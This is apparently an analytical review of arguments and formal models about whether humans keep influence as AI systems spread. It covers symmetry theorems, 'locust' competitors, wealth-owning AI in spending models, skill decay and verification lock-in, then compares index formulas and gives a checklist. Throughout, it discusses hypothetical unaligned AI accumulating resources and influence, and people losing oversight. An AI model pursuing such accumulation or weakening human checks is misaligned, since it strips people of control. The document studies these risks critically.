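The guarantee falls below the coalition's share of the players when the coalition's size is not a whole multiple of the size of the remaining group. A coalition with 75% of the players can make three copies of the remaining 25% and guarantee itself an expected 75%. A coalition with 65% can make only one copy of the other 35%, with some players left over, so it is guaranteed only an expected 50%. A reader pointed out that no better general guarantee is possible.

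A minority has no useful guarantee. Taylor describes a game in which the players who choose the most popular action divide everything. Suppose 51 of 100 players secretly pick one of 1,000 actions at random and all choose it. Each of the other 49 has a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching it, so together they can expect less than 0.1% of the total. The theorem is Taylor's, and the numbers are an illustration. If people's share of resources fell below one-half, symmetry would no longer protect them, although they would not necessarily lose.

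Taylor's majority also has to know what the opposition is doing. In practice, a strategy depends on circumstances such as a player's location. A company in Norway cannot copy a rival in Texas by building on the same plot of land, so it has to work out the rival's general method for turning a location into profit. Taylor leaves open how to infer such a method from someone else's behaviour.

Whether the theorem applies to AI depends on how close the real contest is to being symmetric and constant-sum. Christiano lists eleven ways his assumption could fail.

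### Where copying fails

People may be unable to build AI that pursues their goals as effectively as other AI pursues simpler ones. For example, it is easier to train a system to get clicks than to make its users' lives go well, because clicks are easy to count. Carlsmith separates this disadvantage from one that comes from the values themselves. An AI system that refuses to kill civilians may be at a disadvantage in a war even if training it to refuse took no extra effort. Solving alignment would remove only the first disadvantage.

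A human-led group would also have to spend resources on biological defences that an AI-led group doesn't need, because a pandemic could kill most of the human-led side and leave the AI-led side almost untouched. Greenblatt is optimistic that defences against biological weapons would be good enough within a year or two of AI becoming vastly superhuman, but he accepts that there could be huge problems before then.

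The total to be divided may not be fixed, because a group can threaten to destroy part of it. For example, a human-led group might have 80% of all resources, and a rival with the other 20% might threaten an attack that has a 30% chance of destroying everything. The human-led group would expect to lose 24 percentage points from the attack, so it would do better to hand over any smaller amount. If the human-led group threatened the same attack, the rival would expect to lose only 6 points from it. The larger group has more to lose, and its threat is also less believable if it cares about the people who would die.

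Arms races can leave both sides worse off without giving either an advantage. Carlsmith considers this waste the easier problem, since both sides have a reason to agree to stop. He worries more about competitors he compares to locusts, which want only to grow and consume as fast as possible. Such a competitor might burn all the resources in a galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. A group that wanted to use those resources for something else could copy the strategy only by giving up what it was competing for. It also couldn't negotiate a truce, because the locusts don't mind the waste.

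It is unclear how large this problem is. One reader of Carlsmith's talk thought defence was about 80% likely to be easier than attack in space, and estimated that leaving locusts unconstrained might lose around 20% of the future's value in expectation. That estimate depends on the 80% figure, which no one can test yet. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would probably need some limits on competition, but he warns that the power to impose them carries its own risks.

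People also want things other than long-term influence. In Christiano's example, unaligned AI has 1% of the world and devotes all of it to influencing the future, while people have 99% and devote only a tenth of theirs. The AI ends up with roughly 10% of the influence instead of 1%. Christiano treats this as a one-time loss and suggests a majority might recover some of it by taxing savers.

That is right if people set aside a tenth of their wealth once and let it grow untouched. If they instead spend nine-tenths of their returns every year, the loss recurs. With returns of 10%, their wealth would grow by 1% a year and the AI's by 10%, so the AI would catch up in about 54 years despite starting with 1%. Spending can therefore be a modest cost or a ruinous one, depending on whether it comes out of what people meant to save.

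A participant in the discussion of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues extended Christiano's argument to people who ignore good advice from AI. If only 1% of people listened, human influence over the future might shrink 100-fold, but those who listened would keep theirs. They might also help the others to listen. The argument holds for choices that each person can make separately, such as where to invest.

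It fails for choices that need nearly everyone, as another participant replied. If half of the relevant decision-makers let their AI assistants negotiate a treaty to stop cutting back on oversight of AI, and the other half refuse to take part, the race continues. Unanimous agreement is hard to reach even when most people are sensible. If a treaty needs all ten leading companies and each independently has a 95% chance of joining, the chance that they all join is only about 60%.

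## How the quantity a model tracks shapes its result

A delegation model can show people losing something only if it tracks that thing. Krueger's two-team model tracks who is in charge, so it can show people losing control while their team survives and grows. If it tracked only the team's power, the same events would look like a success.

Experiments on delegation have a similar limitation. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) reviews games in which each member of a group pays into a common pot, and everyone risks a loss if the group misses its target. Groups succeeded significantly more often when members let programmed agents play for them. But tracking only group success would have missed that most participants later said they would rather have played themselves, perhaps because the agents left some members with much more than others.

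Han and colleagues propose that future models of delegation study cooperation, honesty and inequality. These are important, but they are different from influence. One voting study in their review, which comes closer to tracking influence, simulated AI delegates that had learned how absent voters usually vote and voted on their behalf. With these delegates, influence was spread more equally among the voters, and the results stayed close to those under full turnout.

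Four other recent models track household wealth, human skill, spending, and whether people check AI output. Their results differ widely, mostly because of what each includes.

### When every AI system has a human owner

Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, asks how people would save today if they expected AI to take over all human work at some uncertain date. Households in the model own capital, work, save and spend. When transformative AI arrives, AI labour replaces human labour, and each household permanently receives a part of it that depends on its wealth at that moment:

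household's share of AI labour = *k*^*λ* ÷ (sum of *k*^*λ* over all households),

where *k* is the household's capital and *λ* sets how strongly wealth counts. If *λ* is 0, every household gets the same amount. If it is 1, AI labour is proportional to wealth, and as it becomes very large the richest household gets almost everything. For example, suppose there are two households and one is three times as rich as the other. The poorer one gets 25% of the AI labour when *λ* is 1, 10% when it is 2, and 1.2% when it is 4.

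The total amount of labour is fixed, so a household can get more only if another gets less. Each household saves heavily to get ahead of the others, but because they all do this, nobody gets ahead and everyone has given up consumption for nothing. At first they save about 80% of output, which Maresca admits is extreme.

The main result is that competition for AI labour raises interest rates. Only capital counts when the AI labour is divided, so a household that lends its money instead of buying capital gives up part of its claim to that labour and wants a higher interest rate as compensation. With *λ* at 1, the one-year interest rate starts at 9.9% or 16.3%, depending on whose forecasts of AI's arrival the model uses. Without competition for AI labour, it starts at about 3% in both cases. Raising *λ* from 1 to 4 adds at most about 2 percentage points.

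None of this can reduce the human share of AI labour, because households own all of it by assumption. The model also cannot show growing inequality among people, because all households start with the same wealth and beliefs and therefore make the same choices and receive equal shares, whatever *λ* is. Maresca leaves differences in wealth to future work.

The same formula gives a very different result if an AI system can own wealth. Suppose 90 human households each own 1% of all wealth, and an AI system that no person controls owns the remaining 10%. That system gets 10% of the AI labour when *λ* is 1, 53% when it is 2, and 99% when it is 4. People own 90% of the wealth in all three cases, but it is spread among many households, and a high *λ* gives a disproportionate share of AI labour to the largest single owner. The human share is safe in Maresca's model because AI systems cannot own anything,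 not because of how the model divides AI labour.

### When people stop practising

Wealth and ownership do not appear at all in the model by Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*. It tracks people's skill *H* and the fraction of their work that they delegate, *D*, both between 0 and 1:

d*H*/d*t* = *α*(*H* + *ε*)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − *βHD*

d*D*/d*t* = *γ*(*K* − *H*)*D*(1 − *D*) + *δD*²(1 − *D*).

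In the first equation, people learn by doing the work themselves (at rate *α*) and forget what they delegate (at rate *β*). Learning is slow for people with almost no skill, and the small number *ε* lets a complete beginner start. In the second equation, people delegate more when AI's capability *K* exceeds their own skill and when others delegate (*δ*).

When *K* is below 1, there are two stable outcomes. People can keep all their skill and delegate nothing, or lose all of it and delegate everything. Which one they reach depends on where they start.

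Park and colleagues also simulated 100 people with some randomness in their learning and choices. Average skill ended above 0.80 when *K* was below 0.80, but fell to 0.59 at *K* = 0.85 and 0.16 at *K* = 0.90. They therefore put the critical threshold at about 0.85. On their scale, which compares AI with human experts on benchmarks, GPT-4 had already reached 0.86 in March 2023. They note that benchmarks may overstate what AI can do in practice.

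The equations alone have no such threshold, since full skill remains stable until *K* reaches 1. Park and colleagues attribute the difference to random fluctuations that push people past the tipping point. The starting point probably matters too. People in the simulation begin with a skill of about 0.8 and delegate about a tenth of their work. If *α* = *β* and *γ* = *δ*, people who start there become completely dependent under the equations at *K* = 0.85, even without randomness. People who started with more skill and delegated less could avoid this.

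The claim that dependence is nearly irreversible is also weaker than it looks. The paper gives a recovery time of about 78 units in one place and about 2,000 in another. The larger figure assumes that a beginner's slow learning never speeds up. With the paper's values of 0.05 for *α* and 0.01 for *ε*, solving the first equation shows that people who stop using AI completely go from no skill to half of full skill in about 92 units. If *β* is also 0.05, people who delegate fully lose 99% of a skill in the same time. Those rates do not support Park and colleagues' statement that a decade of delegation would take centuries to undo.

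Dependence persists in the model mainly because people keep choosing it. When their skill is low, *K* − *H* is large, so they go back to delegating. An institution could stop them by making everyone work without AI part of the time, which the simulations also test. At *K* = 0.90, requiring this 20% of the time raises final skill from 0.16 to 0.31. Park and colleagues describe this as 92% more capability, but it is still less than a third of full skill. People have to work without AI 40% of the time to end up above half.

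There is some evidence that unused skills fade. Students who had unrestricted access to GPT-4 scored 17% lower than others on exams taken without it. Doctors who had used AI in colonoscopies for 12 weeks detected precancerous growths at a 21% lower rate once the AI was removed. Park and colleagues used each decline to set a forgetting rate in their model, so these cases cannot also test the model. They acknowledge that the evidence supports the forgetting rates but not the threshold, which they call a hypothesis.

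Even if the threshold is real, it applies to skill, which is different from influence. A taxi passenger who cannot drive still chooses the destination. But being unable to drive can limit the passenger's influence, because they may not notice a bad route and cannot take over if the driver refuses to stop. The model is therefore more informative about whether people could take back what they have delegated than about how much influence they have now.

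It may also miss skills that delegation frees people to learn. In an extension with two skills, people who delegate the first can spend the time on the second, which can raise their average skill, but only until AI can do both.

### When AI systems can spend money

*Adopting AI Technologies without Traps* (Yang, Mudireddy and colleagues, 2026) also models fading skills, but its workers plan ahead. (This is a different group from the Yang and colleagues who studied assistants and bystanders.) In one example, a low-skilled worker can do a training task herself and earn 10 points, with a 30% chance of becoming highly skilled. If she delegates the task, she earns 15 points but learns nothing. Her best policy is to do it herself, because a highly skilled worker can later earn 100 points from a novel task.

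The same foresight protects a company in another of the paper's examples. Senior staff with AI produce 30 points each period, while junior staff add nothing and cost 3 points. The company should hire juniors anyway, because the seniors have a 7% chance of leaving each period and only trained juniors can replace them.

Delegation erodes skill in both Yang and colleagues' model and Park and colleagues' model, but only the people in Park and colleagues' model drift into dependence, because they respond to how good AI is today without considering what they will forget. Yang and colleagues calculate what a worker or company should do if it knows all the probabilities, so their results show that people can avoid dependence, but not whether they will. Yang and colleagues also assume that AI cannot do novel tasks. If AI did them as well as a skilled worker, the low-skilled worker in the example would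 do better to delegate her training.

Their third example is about wealth. Let *x*(*t*) list how much money each person or AI system has in period *t*, and let the matrix *P* contain the fraction of its money that each spends on each of the others or on itself. Then

*x*(*t* + 1) = *P* · *x*(*t*).

In the example, two people and an AI system share one unit of money, and whoever has it spends all of it. The first person gets 100 points of benefit if she buys from the AI system and 5 if she buys from the second person. For the second person, buying from the AI system gives 80 points and buying from the first person gives 100. The AI system gets 1,000 points if it spends on itself and 30 if it buys from either person, so it always spends on itself, and money that reaches it never returns to the people.

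The first person can therefore have 100 points once, or 5 points every other period forever. If she values a point in the next period at *γ* times a point now, the second option is worth 5/(1 − *γ*²), which is more than 100 if *γ* is above about 0.975. A person this patient should refuse the better service, so the two people trade only with each other.

The result is much less robust with more people. Suppose 100 people stand in a circle, and each can get 5 points by buying from the next person or 100 by buying from the AI system. Money spent on a neighbour returns only after it has gone all the way round. Buying from a neighbour is then worth it only if *γ* is above 0.9995, so a person would have to discount the future by less than 0.05% a period instead of 2.5%. She would also have to trust the other 99. If she expects any of them to buy from the AI system, she should expect her money never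 to return and take the 100 points herself.

The permanent loss also depends on what the AI system buys. If it regularly spent part of its money on human work, the human share would settle above zero, as it does when a tax returns part of the wealth that humans steadily lose.

Nobody owns the AI system in the example. If the first person owned it, she could collect its earnings, and the money would stay with people. Maresca rules out ownership by AI and finds no loss of human wealth, while Yang and colleagues rule out human ownership of the AI system and find that people can lose wealth permanently. The results differ entirely because of these assumptions. The trading example also has a fixed amount of money, so people cannot get richer while their share falls. It tracks only who has the money, so it cannot show whether people who have money still make the decisions.

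### When people stop checking

*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) tracks how people use AI output. Users can follow any of five strategies, which range from accepting a conclusion only after working out its justification themselves to accepting AI output by default. The three in between are developing ideas jointly with AI, checking its output before use, and saving careful checking for high-stakes decisions.

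A user's next strategy depends on her current one, her history and priorities, how much she trusts the AI system, how many errors she notices, and how much effort checking takes. These factors can reinforce each other. Someone who mainly wants to produce a lot will check less, so she will notice fewer errors and trust the system more. Hila calls this throughput lock-in. More cautious users may settle into checking only what matters most.

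Hila then considers society as a whole, first adding up individual habits, then letting people influence their neighbours, and finally including institutions that set rules. Three outcomes are plausible: nearly everyone accepts AI output by default, a lasting minority keeps checking, or institutions make people show where their work came from.

The first outcome is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person gains by delegating more but everyone ends up worse off. Hila describes the benefit of delegating as the quality of the results divided by the effort, plus a gain from doing what others do. Quality falls once too many people delegate, because errors spread and fewer people can spot them.

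Some invented numbers show how this can trap people. Let *n* be the fraction of people who delegate without checking. Suppose checked work has a quality of 0.9 and takes 1 unit of effort, while unchecked work takes 0.5 and has a quality of 0.8 − 0.4*n*. People also gain 0.5 times the fraction of others who work the same way. Then

benefit of checking = 0.9 + 0.5(1 − *n*) = 1.4 − 0.5*n*

benefit of delegating = (0.8 − 0.4*n*)/0.5 + 0.5*n* = 1.6 − 0.3*n*.

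Each person does better by delegating, whatever the others do. But everyone gets 1.4 if they all check and 1.3 if they all delegate. If one person goes back to checking while the others still delegate, that person gets 0.9.

An institution could change this by penalizing unchecked work. If everyone still checks, any penalty above 0.2 keeps them checking. If everyone already delegates, the penalty must exceed 0.4 before it is worthwhile for the first person to start checking again. With these numbers, preventing lock-in takes half the penalty needed to reverse it.

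Hila assumes the order of the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma and offers no simulation or data. The paper therefore makes a reasonable case that lock-in could happen but gives little indication of how likely it is.

In this lock-in, people lose reliable work and AI systems gain nothing. A person who accepts every result might still be getting what she asked for, while one who checks everything might have no say in which projects AI systems pursue, like the director who can only veto purchases. Hila's variable is closest to a decision share that isn't weighted by stakes.

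### Combining several measures into one number

A researcher who tracks only one variable gives no weight to any other kind of influence. The researcher could instead track several variables and average them, but the type of average also affects the result.

Suppose that in country A people own all the capital and can block any proposal. Human judgement settles 40% of decisions, weighted by how much is at stake, and people choose the purpose of 10% of new investment. In country B, AI systems own some of the capital and people can block only some proposals, but people have more say over decisions and new investment.

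| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership share | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Decision share, weighted by stakes | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Power to prevent action | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Direction share | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| **Arithmetic mean** | **0.63** | **0.53** |
| **Geometric mean** | **0.45** | **0.52** |
| **Minimum** | **0.10** | **0.40** |

People have more influence in country A by the arithmetic mean, but less by the geometric mean and the minimum. (The geometric mean of four numbers is the fourth root of their product.)

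The arithmetic mean treats all four kinds of influence as perfect substitutes. If people in country A lost their last 0.1 of direction share, a gain of 0.1 in decision share would fully offset the loss. People could have no say over new investment and still score 0.6 or more.

The geometric mean depends on proportional changes. If the direction share fell from 0.1 to 0.05, the decision share would have to double from 0.4 to 0.8 to keep the mean the same. Losses in one kind of influence therefore get harder to offset as that kind runs out, and if any kind reaches zero, so does the mean.

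With the minimum, a high share on one measure can't make up for a low share on another. Country A scores 0.1 whether people settle 40% of decisions or all of them, and only a higher direction share would improve its score.

These are three points on a continuous scale. For any number *p* other than zero, one can take the average of *x*^*p* over the four measures and raise the result to the power 1/*p*. This gives the arithmetic mean when *p* is 1, approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0, and approaches the minimum as *p* becomes very negative. Country B overtakes country A when *p* falls below about 0.4. (Heitzig and Potham make a similar choice when they decide how far one person's power can make up for another's weakness.)

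The right value depends partly on whether people can turn one kind of influence into another. An auditor in country A could test this by asking the owners of 100 companies to try to redirect an investment that AI systems have planned. If 90 succeed easily, owners can direct investments when they want to. The low direction share then mostly reflects delegation, and a formula that allows a lot of substitution is reasonable. If only three succeed, ownership provides little more than income, and the minimum is more accurate.

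Sometimes people need every kind of influence at once. To get a new railway, for example, they might need to put it on the agenda, win the decision, stop rival plans and control the money. If lacking any one of these would prevent the railway, it makes sense to multiply the measures instead of adding them. The product is 0.04 for country A and 0.072 for country B. Products always rank countries in the same order as geometric means do.

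None of these formulas accounts for how one kind of influence can restore the others. If people in country A can still change the law, they may be able to require human approval of large investments and so raise both the decision share and the direction share. But people who own everything and cannot change the law may have no way to raise either share. A formula that treats the measures symmetrically cannot represent this difference.

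The ranking also depends on which measures are included. Country A leads on the arithmetic mean only because the mean includes the power to prevent action. Without it, both countries score exactly 0.5. The power to prevent action is also the measure that an institution can most easily satisfy on paper. Anyone who publishes a single index of human influence should therefore also publish its components and show whether the ranking changes when one of them is left out.

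### A checklist for delegation models

Five questions reveal most of what a delegation model assumes about human influence.

1. **Who can hold resources?** If only people can, their combined share of wealth cannot fall. If an AI system can hold resources and nobody owns it, check whether anything it earns can return to people.
2. **Can people undo the delegation?** Look for an action that takes work or money back, for who can take it, and for what it costs. The RAND model, for example, includes no such action.
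3. **Do losses recur?** If they do, check whether they shrink over time or whether something offsets them.
4. **Does skill decay?** If it does not, people can resume any task immediately, however long they have delegated it. If it does, check how fast they relearn and whether they can foresee the loss.
5. **Which variable is the conclusion about?** Compare the words in the title and abstract with the quantity in the equations.

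The answers for the four models are very different.

| | Maresca | Park and colleagues | Yang and colleagues | Hila |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can hold resources? | Only households | The model has no resources | People and AI systems | The model has no resources |
| Can people undo the delegation? | No, the division of AI labour is permanent | Yes, but they go back to AI while it is better | Workers can; money that reaches the AI system never returns | Yes, but it costs more when others delegate |
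| Do losses recur? | No | Yes, while people delegate | Yes for skill; one purchase loses all the money in the trading example | Quality falls as more people delegate |
| Does skill decay? | No | Yes | Yes for workers, not in the trading example | Yes, as one reason why quality falls |
| What is the conclusion about? | Interest rates and saving | Human skill | The best policy for someone who plans ahead | How people use AI output, and its quality |

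A model can't provide evidence about an outcome that it leaves out or rules out by assumption. The title of Park and colleagues' paper refers to "irreversible dependency", which a reader could easily take to mean that people permanently lose control. The paper's equations describe people who can no longer do a task, but they don't include whether AI systems still do that task the way people want. In Maresca's model, households keep all the AI labour for ever because the model gives them no way to lose it, so this result isn't evidence that real owners would keep theirs.
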